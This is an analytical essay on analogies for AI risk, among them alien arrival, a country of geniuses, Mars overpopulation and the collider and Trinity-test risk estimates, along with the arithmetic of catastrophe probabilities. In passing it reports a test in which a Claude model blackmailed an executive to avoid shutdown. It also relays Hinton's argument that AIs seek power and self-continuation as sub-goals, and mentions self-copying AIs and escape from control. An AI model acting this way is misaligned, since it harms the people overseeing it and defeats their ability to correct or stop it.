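Acemoglu stresses AI dangers he could already see in 2021. Companies were using AI to automate work, which displaced workers and widened inequality. In his view, this automation also did little for productivity, because executives overlooked uses of AI that would have helped people do their jobs better. Algorithms were spreading misinformation, and governments and companies were using AI to monitor and manipulate billions of people. Acemoglu considers the damage to democracy especially serious because democratic politics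 is how a society restrains its elites, including those who run technology companies. He does not dismiss the longer-term risks out of hand, but he argues that a technology industry intent on automation, manipulation and surveillance is a poor foundation for dealing with them.

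## Is advanced AI like the arrival of a superior alien civilization?

An asteroid can't have goals or respond to people's plans, which is one of the main complaints about Tegmark's comparison. Aliens could do both, and they might also bring something people want, such as a cure for cancer. For these reasons, several of the best-known people who warn about AI compare it to aliens instead.

### From a message to an invasion fleet

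Stephen Hawking wrote the 2014 op-ed with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek while *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine, was in cinemas. They asked readers to imagine that a superior alien civilization sent a message saying "We'll arrive in a few decades." Humanity probably wouldn't reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", they wrote, but that was more or less how the world was treating AI. They said there was little serious research on the problem outside four non-profit institutes, which they named.

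The alien analogy leaves open whether the aliens would be friendly or hostile. The article that makes the analogy describes AI as potentially "the best or worst thing to happen to humanity", so preparing for AI includes preparing to benefit from it.

Geoffrey Hinton used the alien analogy differently when he left Google in May 2023. In The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), he says it is as if aliens had landed and people hadn't quite noticed "because they speak very good English". PaLM, a Google language model, had shocked him with its ability to explain why a joke was funny.

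*'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reports a third version, from a talk the historian Yuval Noah Harari gave in London in September 2023. Harari said people would be terrified if he announced that an alien species would arrive in five years. The aliens might be nice and even cure cancer, but they would take away humanity's power to control the world. He added that this threat was coming from California instead of outer space.

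By 2025 Hinton's alien analogy had come to involve an invasion fleet, which he spots through a telescope in Keen On America's account. An unsigned blog post, *Why the "Godfather of AI" Fears His Own Creation* (2025), quotes a longer version in which the fleet is ten years away and "we're constructing these aliens" ourselves. The post gives no source for the quotation, so the wording may not be Hinton's.

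| Version | Warning time | What the aliens intend | Where they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and co-authors, 2014 | A few decades | Unstated | On their way |
| Hinton, 2023 | None | Unstated | Already here, unnoticed |
| Harari, 2023 | Five years | Perhaps kindness, but they take control | On their way, from California |
| Hinton, 2025 | About ten years | Invasion | In sight, and under construction on Earth |

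The warning times in these analogies are imprecise. Taken literally, they mean Harari's aliens land in 2028, Hinton's fleet arrives in about 2035, and the op-ed's aliens might not arrive until the 2040s. But Harari told the same audience that people might have 5, 10 or 30 years left in control.

The aliens' intentions matter more to the argument. Everyone agrees that people should prepare for an invasion, but calling it an invasion assumes that the newcomers are hostile, and people disagree about whether AI would act against them. Harari assumes less, since his aliens may be kind and still end human control. Arguing that AI won't be evil therefore doesn't rebut him. But his version also makes the conclusion less obvious, because some people would gladly give up a good deal of control for a cure for cancer.

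Hinton's 2023 remark meant that people did not understand what they were talking to. It wasn't about preparation, since it is too late to prepare for aliens who have already landed.

### Two meanings of "alien"

People who call AI alien may mean that something more capable than humans is coming and that people should prepare for it. Or they may mean that AI thinks so differently from people that nobody can work out its goals from human experience.

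The claim that the newcomers are more powerful than us and the claim that their minds are strange could each be true without the other. If the approaching fleet carried humans from a forgotten colony with far better weapons, people would have good reason to prepare, even though the visitors' minds would be familiar. An octopus has a very strange mind, with most of its nerve cells in its arms, but octopuses don't threaten humanity.

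The op-ed compares AI's arrival to that of aliens, but other writers use the analogy to describe AI's mind. In *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) quotes Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks, who wrote that it was as if a space alien had suddenly appeared and could communicate "in an eerily human way". He then asked what kind of intelligence it had, if it wasn't human. Harari uses the analogy in both ways, as he also calls AI "an alien intelligence" because it isn't organic.

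If nobody can read an AI's goals, it is unclear how anyone could know that it will want control. Hinton answers that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek power. He told Digital Watch's interviewer that an AI agent has to be able to set itself sub-goals, just as a person who wants to travel from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. More power helps with nearly everything, so an agent will tend to adopt it as a sub-goal whatever its final goal is. Staying switched on also helps with nearly any goal.

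This is a good reply, but it assumes that the AI, like us, pursues goals over time and works out what would help it achieve them. The stranger its mind, the less sure anyone can be that it does this. So someone who predicts that AI will seek power can't also insist that its mind is beyond all human understanding.

### The arrival claim, premise by premise

Written out as a consistency argument, the claim runs:

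1. If people learned that a more capable civilization would arrive within a few decades, they ought to start preparing at once.
2. AI more capable than people is likely to arrive in a similar time.
3. Once it exists, it could take control from people, whether or not it wished them harm.
4. Preparation could improve the outcome.
5. People are preparing far less than the danger warrants.
6. Therefore they ought to prepare much more, starting now.

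Few people would deny that we should prepare if we knew a superior alien civilization was coming. But a civilization that can travel between stars might be so far ahead of us that no preparation would make any difference.

The case for preparing is stronger for AI than for aliens, because people can influence what AI is like. Hinton proposes "AI mothers", systems with strong maternal instincts towards humans. He told The Spectator that a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Nobody could give maternal instincts to approaching aliens. It is far from clear that anybody can give them to an AI either, and Hinton himself pointed out that the gap in intelligence between mother and baby is much smaller than the one between humans and advanced AI would be.

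The claim that AI will surpass people within decades is harder to establish. In the op-ed, people learn from a single message that the aliens exist, that they are superior and roughly when they will come. Nobody has received such a message about superintelligence. The closest thing is Dario Amodei's argument, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that if AI keeps improving exponentially, it will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. He grants that this is not certain but says a decade-long record supports it.

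In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), Mitchell argued that discussions of superhuman AI suffered from flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence. In about 2021, she told the mathematician Steven Strogatz that machines could not transfer their brilliance to any domain they hadn't trained on. Strogatz reminded her of this in July 2026, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* By then, an AI had combined two parts of mathematics in a new way to solve the unit distance problem, an old question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

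Mitchell called this creative and said she would never have dreamed that training on human language and images could take AI so far. But she doubted that "transfer" means much for a system that has learned from nearly all published mathematics, and she wanted to know how many wrong paths it had tried first. Her surprise doesn't show that superintelligence is near, but the evidence for rapid progress is much stronger than it was in 2014, when the op-ed's examples were self-driving cars, a computer that won at *Jeopardy!* and assistants such as Siri.

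The op-ed imagines ways such an AI could take control, such as outsmarting financial markets and human leaders and developing weapons people can't understand. Hinton points to a language model that decided to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off. Axios describes a case of this kind, a test in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed an executive over a supposed affair to avoid being shut down. Hinton's interviewer raised the view of Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, that such a system would have bad intentions only if people designed them into it. Hinton replied that nobody had trained the model to blackmail anyone and that it had picked up the idea from text on the internet.

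That is a fair answer to LeCun about intentions, but blackmailing someone in a test is far less than controlling the world. Intelligence also doesn't always bring power. The physicists who built the atomic bomb at Los Alamos answered to an army general, and many Nobel laureates have bosses. Hinton can reply that these people were only slightly cleverer than those in charge of them, and that a superintelligence would have a much larger advantage. Humans have never dealt with anything that much more intelligent than themselves, so history offers little guidance on what would happen.

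The complaint about lack of preparation is now the most out of date. In July 2025, Hinton still thought that very little was being done about the existential threat. But according to Fortune (2026), AI companies now talk openly about superintelligence, and OpenAI has published a 13-page policy paper on it that calls for something like a New Deal. Hinton now complains instead that companies are all pursuing more intelligence without asking what kind of beings they are creating. The careless reply about the lights no longer describes the companies well, though they may still be preparing for the wrong things.

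### Aliens that learned from human writing

Unlike visitors from another star, language models learn almost entirely from human writing, such as novels and internet forums. They first learn to predict how a piece of text continues. Anthropic gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference and he has to choose between helping a friend and protecting his own ambitions. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each of them believes and wants. AI systems therefore contain a great deal of information about human motives, which is a strong objection to the claim that their minds would be alien to ours.

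However, a model can know about human motives without having them. Anthropic compares the model to an author who has to understand the characters in a story, and an author can write a convincing murderer without being one. In a related article, Anthropic distinguishes the human-like characters, which it calls personas, from the AI system itself, which "may or may not be human-like". A friendly conversation with a chatbot is therefore much better evidence about the character than about the system that produces it.

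If Hinton is right that the model in the blackmail case learned the tactic from human writing, its behaviour wasn't alien, and any reader of thrillers might have predicted it. That would weaken the claim that AI has an alien mind, but it wouldn't make the system any safer.

Hinton's remark about good English also makes it hard to test the claim that AI has an alien mind. If odd behaviour reveals an alien mind, and normal behaviour only shows that the alien speaks our language well, then no behaviour could count against the claim.

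Hinton himself doesn't seem to think AI is all that alien. In the abstract of his MIT talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, he rejects the idea that AIs cannot have subjective experience, emotions or genuine desires. Many people who consider AI ordinary software would find this picture far more human than their own. His warnings rest mainly on how capable AI will become and how useful power is, so they would still apply even if AI's mind turned out to be quite familiar.

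### Many systems, built step by step

Unlike an alien fleet that lands all at once, AI comes as a series of competing products, most of them somewhat better than the last. This gives people the advantage of studying weak systems before anyone builds strong ones. Harari thinks AI could still improve too fast for people to adapt, and compares AI in 2023 to an amoeba that could become a *T. rex* within 10 or 20 years. Gradual progress also means there may never be a day alarming enough to make people act.

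Hinton doesn't find it reassuring that there could be many AI systems. He told The Spectator that if several human-level AIs existed, the one that made the most copies of itself would win, as a more infectious variant of a virus does, and being nice to humans might not help it copy itself. Copies of one model can also pool what they learn. Hinton estimates that a person conveys about 100 bits of information in a sentence, whereas copies of a model with a trillion weights (adjustable numbers) can share trillions of bits by averaging those weights. Thousands of copies may therefore act more like a single, very well-informed agent than like many separate ones.

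But rival companies don't pool their models' weights, so several separate camps of AIs could remain, which gives Hinton some hope. He wants researchers to make sure the most powerful systems are benevolent, so that those systems can keep malevolent ones under control. His evolutionary argument gives reason to doubt this would last, since a system that looks after humans might lose to one that puts all its resources into copying itself. But the argument assumes that AIs would be free to copy themselves, and companies currently decide how many copies of a model to run.

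### Builders with stock options

Companies build AI and could stop. This matters even more in the alien comparison than in the asteroid one, because companies also decide much of what AI systems will be like, though that helps only if they choose well. Hinton told Fortune that someone with stock options who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would "just build a huge computer and get on with it", while someone who cared about humanity's future might try many approaches, hoping to develop better beings.

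Harari thinks people can't simply stop developing technology, but he points out that a company that develops a system doesn't have to deploy it. People would have no such choice about the arrival of aliens. The distinction is useful, but choosing not to deploy a system offers less protection than it first appears to. In the hacking incidents of summer 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic did their damage during tests, so keeping them from the public would not have prevented it.

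### Does AI have purposes of its own?

Skeptics say that the comparison assumes AI has purposes, as aliens that crossed space to reach Earth would. People readily see purposes where there are none. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a classic experiment in which people watched an animation of simple geometric shapes and saw a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for a similar effect in which fluent text gives the impression of a mind behind it, much as a cloud can seem to have a face.

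Freire and colleagues describe an "agentic tool" as an alternative to both ordinary tools and persons. It can pursue goals and act with some autonomy, but people set its objectives, limits and conditions of use. This description suits current AI better than "alien" does. People build chatbots, whereas aliens would come here on their own initiative. Competing AI products also have no common plan or loyalty that would make them a civilization.

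A misaligned AI system can still do harm without any wish to rule. Hinton argues that power is useful for goals of any origin, including those a user gives the system. Skeptics and believers disagree mainly about whether the limits people set will hold as systems become more capable. An agentic tool that got around those limits would cause many of the problems people expect from aliens.

### Mitchell's criticism

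Melanie Mitchell agrees that AI works very differently from people. She told Quanta Magazine that this is why many describe it as alien, even though it learned from human language. But she objects to drawing conclusions about AI's abilities from an impression of what sort of mind it has. In February 2026, she discussed "alien intelligence" on the podcast Many Minds as one of seven common metaphors for AI. According to NEPC's *AI … Minding Our Language*, her article in *Science* classifies many of the field's usual terms, including "neural networks" and "machine learning", as "AI-as-mind" metaphors. "Alien intelligence" arguably belongs with them, because it still encourages people to picture a mind, though not a human one.

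She describes a better use of the phrase in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk she gave at a machine learning conference in 2025. Psychologists already study babies and animals, whose minds also differ from an adult human's and who can't explain themselves. They have learned not to trust first impressions, such as that a monkey is smiling when it is terrified.

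Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face or if the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse was reading tiny changes of expression that showed him when to stop.

Mitchell's group did something similar with AI, using visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When humans got the answer right, they also stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for OpenAI's o3 and two other models. The rest of the time, the models' stated rules were wrong or relied on a feature the puzzle's author hadn't intended. Newer models have since overtaken o3, so the numbers are dated, but the method still works.

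These results support a modest version of the claim about AI minds, since AI can reach a correct answer in an unexpected way. But they count against the strong version, that an AI's mind is unreadable, because the researchers used experiments to learn something about how the AI reached its answer. They also add to doubts about safety tests, because a model that solves a puzzle for the wrong reason may also pass a test for the wrong reason.

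*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) objects more broadly to arguments that AI will certainly cause some outcome because it is just like something else. Its author values metaphors as aids to intuition and uses them in teaching. Calling AI alien can help in this way by reminding people to check their assumptions, but they can't use the comparison to predict what AI will do.

### Would an invasion unite humanity?

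In the blog post's version of Hinton's fleet, the whole world would be "terrified and united in preparation", but Hinton's own account of the AI industry gives reasons to doubt this prediction. He told The Spectator in 2023 that there was no chance of a pause, because China wouldn't pause if the West did. Companies were under similar pressure. He said Google had kept its chatbots to itself while it was ahead, but had to release them once OpenAI had given ChatGPT to Microsoft.

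People may fail to unite partly because they don't yet believe in the danger, as a defender of the analogy could argue. By September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace, which would have been hard to imagine when Hinton gave that interview. But disbelief can't be the whole explanation, because many people in the race believe in the danger and carry on.

AI offers large rewards to whoever gets it first, so each country hopes to own the most powerful system, whereas none would expect to own an invading alien fleet. Axios quotes Amodei calling AI "such a glittering prize" that human civilization finds it very difficult to restrain it at all. He puts the money at stake at trillions of dollars a year.

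Real invaders have often failed to unite the people they threatened. When Hernán Cortés marched on the Aztec capital in 1519, the Tlaxcalans first fought him and then joined him, because the Aztecs were their old enemies. A government that expected aliens to land might likewise consider allying with them against its neighbours.

People may have good reason to prepare even if they wouldn't unite, but fear alone won't produce cooperation. Rivals also have to believe that whoever wins the race would lose control of the AI along with everyone else. Hinton told Digital Watch's interviewer that China and the United States each fear losing the race but could still collaborate on training AI to be less likely to take over, which he called the "thin end of a wedge". Neither government would gain from an AI takeover, so they share that threat even while they compete in other areas.

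### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026) describes as a 20,000-word warning, on 26 January 2026. It opens with the aliens of *Contact*, but its main comparison is with people. Amodei asks readers to imagine that they are the national security adviser of a major state and must decide what to do when a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. Amodei thinks a competent official's report would probably call this the most serious national security threat in a century, "possibly ever".

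This version still describes an arrival, but it doesn't involve strange minds or unknown technology. Readers have some idea of what clever people can do, and can imagine what 50 million of them might do together. They also know that a country can be dangerous without being evil, so someone who finds talk of aliens silly may take this version more seriously.

The comparison also leaves out some of what makes AI worrying. People in a new country would need food and sleep, care about their children and fear death, so other governments could trade with them or threaten them. An AI might have none of these needs. Amodei acknowledges that the analogy is not perfect, because the geniuses' motives could be anything from completely obedient to "strange and alien". He therefore treats an alien mind as one possibility among several.

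An obedient country of geniuses would be dangerous in another way, because its actions would depend on who gave the orders. The alien stories leave out this danger because no one on Earth commands the fleet. Amodei, who runs an AI company, discusses it at length. He fears authoritarian governments with powerful AI, especially China's, and he names AI companies as the next tier of risk.

His comparison shares a fault with the fleet analogy. Nobody in the story builds the country, so the adviser can only respond to it and never gets to ask whether it should exist. But a rival may want the country for itself, while hardly anyone would want the invasion fleet. Patel's interview with Amodei, for example, covered why China and America can't both have a country of geniuses.

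## What do comparisons with Mars, particle colliders and the first atomic test show?

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, had compared fear of AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars by February 2015, in an interview with the website Fusion. The interview is still available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, and Robohub (2015), a robotics news site, linked to it on 27 February. Tegmark dates the remark to 2016, but Ng was repeating it by then. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that he used it at a San Francisco conference that March.

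A forum post from March 2015, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means unfriendly AI), quotes a longer version of Ng's Mars comparison. Ng said that hundreds of years from now, when people have colonized Mars, pollution may be killing them there, and someone may ask how he can not care. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now."

The short version of the Mars comparison leaves out the timescale, which the argument depends on. Crowding on Mars is a silly worry because large numbers of people won't live there for centuries, if ever. Ng thought dangerous AI was similarly distant. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that AI might need hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, and he gave the same range for general intelligence in Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*. He added on Quora, in *Andrew Ng Explains if Artificial Intelligence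 Is A Threat To Humanity*, that people hadn't even landed on Mars yet.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, replies that the safety work might take even longer. Stuart Russell makes a similar point with his example of an asteroid due in 2069. Russell also criticizes the Mars comparison itself, in a passage of *Human Compatible* that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote in *AI Risk Skepticism*. He points out that hardly anyone is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas the world already spends heavily on making AI more capable. He suggests that a better comparison is a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

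AI has advanced a great deal since 2015, while still nobody has landed on Mars. The researchers surveyed in 2023 were already thinking in decades rather than centuries. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes how Jacob Tsimerman announced, just after receiving a Fields Medal, that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed. One mathematician's expectations prove little, but he knows the work he expects to disappear. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, says Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do "anytime soon". That is a much more modest claim than Ng's. Superintelligence might still be centuries away, but anyone who says so in 2026 has to give reasons.

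Ng's other claim, that early work is unproductive, was easier to defend. The computer scientist Michael Littman said in 2015 that designing protection against a future AI was a bit like trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that AI is already in use, so people can develop it and its safeguards together. That answer is stronger now than when they gave it, because engineers can study real failures from the hacking incidents of 2026.

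### A machine that might destroy the Earth

Ng's argument was about when a danger might arrive. Particle colliders had start dates, so people who feared them didn't need to argue about timing. They wanted to know how small the chance of disaster had to be before it was acceptable to take it.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in New York State, was built to smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that it might produce a strangelet, a speck of a hypothetical substance called strange matter. If strange matter were stable, and if a negatively charged speck of it survived long enough to come to rest, it might fuse with ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the planet. Theorists had good reasons to think that no such speck could exist. They also had evidence from the Moon, which has survived 4.5 billion years of similar collisions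 caused by cosmic rays.

Two groups of physicists used such observations to set upper limits on the risk. A panel from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, concluded from the rate at which stars explode that ten years of running RHIC had less than a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth. The panel called this limit "safe and stringent" and said the machine could safely run for 500 million years.

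In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent showed that this was wrong. There are 50 million ten-year runs in 500 million years. If each carried a 2 in 100 million risk of destroying the Earth, the chance of destruction over the whole period would be about 63%. The other group wrote in the first version of their paper that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticized it, but as he understands it, the US government had by then authorized the experiment, based partly on that version.

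Kent's main complaint was that nobody had multiplied the probability by the number of people who would die. The product is the expected number of deaths:

expected deaths = probability of catastrophe × number of people killed

The CERN panel's limit on the risk, multiplied by the six billion people then alive, allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought politicians would clearly never have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. He argued that a chance of killing everyone that works out at 120 expected deaths is at least as bad, since most people would rather avoid a gamble with such stakes. The panel's leader, Alvaro de Rujula, called the multiplication "absurd".

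Kent then looked for a standard in existing policy. British rules on nuclear waste did not accept a risk above one in a million per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. Killing everyone would mean about six billion deaths, roughly a billion times as many, so a consistent rule would require the risk to be about a billion times smaller, or 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> per year. He also offered a stricter figure, 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>, for those who count the future generations who would never be born.

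He noted that the physicists had calculated limits, not estimates. If current theory is right, the true risk was zero. In response to the objection that his standard ignored the benefits of physics, he conceded that they might justify a risk, but said they could not make it negligible. He criticized what some policymakers called the asteroid test, which allows people to create a new extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. He wrote that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could hardly defend itself by saying that far more people die of natural causes.

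The comparison makes the risk from AI look easier to estimate than it is. The collider's defenders could calculate a limit on the risk from collisions that had already occurred in nature, including on the Moon. AI companies can't do the same because there is no known case of a superintelligence operating without causing harm. Kent also wanted people with no stake in an experiment to help judge it, and wanted the acceptable level of risk agreed before anyone knew whether the experiment would meet it.

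### Who has to prove what?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) applies a similar rule to AI: the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday.

Price's argument is about the burden of proof. A criminal court makes the prosecution prove its case because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than acquitting a guilty one. An emergency room does the reverse with chest pain, treating many healthy people as possible heart patients to avoid sending a sick one home. In both cases, who has to produce the evidence depends on which mistake would be worse. Wrongly dismissing a threat to everyone alive would be about as bad as a mistake can get, so Price wants very strong evidence from people who would dismiss one. He thinks those who find this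 unfair have missed a basic principle of risk management.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts of the booster rockets, warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials were appalled at the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, but the engineers Richard Feynman asked afterwards estimated the chance was closer to one in 100.

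Price wants a stricter standard for AI and suggests taking it from commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. He calls this rate a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

That standard is hard to apply, because an airline's risk is measured per flight and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. One in ten million per model, per year and per century are very different standards. Price's rule is more convincing as a guide to what people should investigate than to what they should forbid. An emergency room can tolerate false alarms because a test is cheap and most patients go home the same day. A mistaken halt to AI would do far more harm than an unnecessary test.

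Price ends by asking the skeptics whether they have made a realistic estimate of the chance that they are wrong. Three other philosophers had already worked out how to include that chance in the calculation.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Suppose physicists study a new machine and calculate a one in a billion chance that it will destroy the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the physicists' argument is sound. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The full probability is then:

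P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it is flawed. The physicists have calculated only P(X|A), which is 10<sup>-9</sup>. Suppose their argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that even then there is only a one in a thousand chance of disaster. This gives:

P(X) = (10<sup>-9</sup> × 0.999) + (10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-3</sup>) ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.000001

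The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake. If they checked their work and lowered their figure to one in a trillion, the total would barely change.

Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand may be too low a guess for the chance of a serious flaw. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1 to 2% of the time, though lives depend on them. Physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. They had overlooked what one form of lithium would do, so the explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

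The RHIC safety case also had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom identified in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. They noted that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be left on a destroyed planet to notice. After correcting for this, they still put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

The formula's weak point is P(X|not A). A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, as Tegmark and Bostrom's correction shows. If the chance of disaster were one in a billion even with a flawed proof of safety, the physicists' figure would stand. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. They also answer the complaint that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. They say that because there is no plausible way for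 dropping a pencil to end the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

Independent safety arguments justify more confidence than smaller probability estimates do. Physicists argued that any tiny black holes made by CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would evaporate, and that those that didn't would be unable to shed their electric charge. If both arguments were wrong, dangerous black holes made by cosmic rays should long ago have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup>. Human reasoning isn't reliable enough to support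 a number that small, but three good arguments are still a strong reason to switch the collider on.

The formula applies differently to AI, because nobody has calculated a one in a billion risk for superintelligence. Suppose someone is 95% sure of an argument that AI can never take control, and thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the argument is wrong. They should put the overall chance at 5% × 20%, or 1%, not zero. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. Someone whose argument implies a 90% chance of doom, but who sees a 30% chance that it is flawed and a 10% chance of doom in that case, should lower their estimate to 66%.

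### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion might get hot enough to start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world. The main worry was that nitrogen nuclei, which make up most of the air, would fuse and release energy. The reaction could spread only if it produced energy faster than the surrounding air carried it away. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated both rates and found that the energy would be lost faster than it was produced. The Trinity test went ahead in New Mexico in July 1945.

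Konopinski and two colleagues set out the analysis in a Los Alamos paper. Kent finds the analysis convincing but notes that they left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and that they recommended more work. They did not estimate that probability.

The famous odds come from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told her that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent can't see how anyone could have calculated such a number. In 2000, he asked Bethe about it through a colleague. Bethe replied that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe thought it made no sense to speak of a probability,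 because no plausible explosion could create the conditions for such a catastrophe.

Compton never corrected the interview, however, so Kent infers that he did say it. If so, the number is poor evidence about the danger, but it suggests that Compton thought three in a million was about the most anyone should risk, even during a world war. Kent adds that Buck's readers don't seem to have minded.

In 2025, Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a "Compton constant" for AI, the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. According to press accounts, he wanted companies to calculate it before they built such a system, and put it at about 90% himself. The name is unfortunate if Bethe was right about where Compton got his number. The bigger problem is that no one has an equation for whether an AI will escape. Konopinski could look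 up how nitrogen behaves and work out how fast air loses heat, but any company's constant would depend on assumptions that a rival could reject. The demand still has some merit, because a company that had to publish a figure would also have to publish its assumptions, which outsiders could then challenge.

Skeptics also cite the Trinity story. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* treats the Manhattan Project as a model because its scientists investigated whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere until they had enough evidence to decide. It argues that people who warn about AI should be as disciplined, including Amodei, who fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within a year. But in 1942 the physicists took the danger seriously without first requiring proof that the atmosphere would burn.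 The people who wanted to set off the bomb showed that it wouldn't, so the precedent supports Price's view of the burden of proof.

### Multiplying by eight billion

By Kent's method, a three in a million chance of killing everyone comes to about 7,000 expected deaths for the world population of 1945, or 24,000 for today's eight billion. A 10% chance comes to 800 million expected deaths for today's population.

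Few estimates of the risk from AI are nearly as low as Compton's limit of three in a million. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study in which 89 practised forecasters and other experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%. That is more than a thousand times Compton's limit, though people quote it as a reassuring number.

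| Probability of killing everyone | Where it comes from | Expected deaths among eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 million | CERN panel's upper limit for ten years of RHIC | 160 |
| 1 in 10 million | Price's airline standard | 800 |
| 3 in a million | Compton's reported limit | 24,000 |
| 0.38% | Forecasters' estimate for AI this century | 30 million |
| 10% | Median answer in the latest survey of AI researchers | 800 million |

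The rows differ in quality, since the first comes from astronomical data and the last two from opinion. They also cover different lengths of time, which the press often confuses. The Irish Times reports that an Anthropic researcher gave a more than 10% chance of extinction by 2030, while the headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives the same odds for the next ten years. Spread evenly, 10% is about 2.6% a year in the first case and 1% a year in the second. The difference hardly matters for Kent's purposes, because his standard of 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year is far below both, but it matters a good deal to someone deciding how fast to act.

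Many people distrust calculations that weigh extinction against other outcomes. Homeland Security Newswire complains that extinction "distorts the arithmetic", because once it appears on one side of a calculation, almost any sacrifice on the other side looks tolerable. Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging is an extreme case. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you a fantastic benefit tomorrow in return. You doubt him, so he raises the offer. If you decide by multiplying probabilities by benefits, he can always name a benefit large enough to make you hand over the wallet.

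*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, or even a few orders of magnitude smaller, is nothing like the mugger's offer. People wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks. The post suggests that the worry about mugging becomes reasonable at around 1 in 10<sup>10</sup>. This answers the objection for most estimates of AI risk, but not for Kent's strictest standards for colliders, which require people to care about chances of 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> or less.

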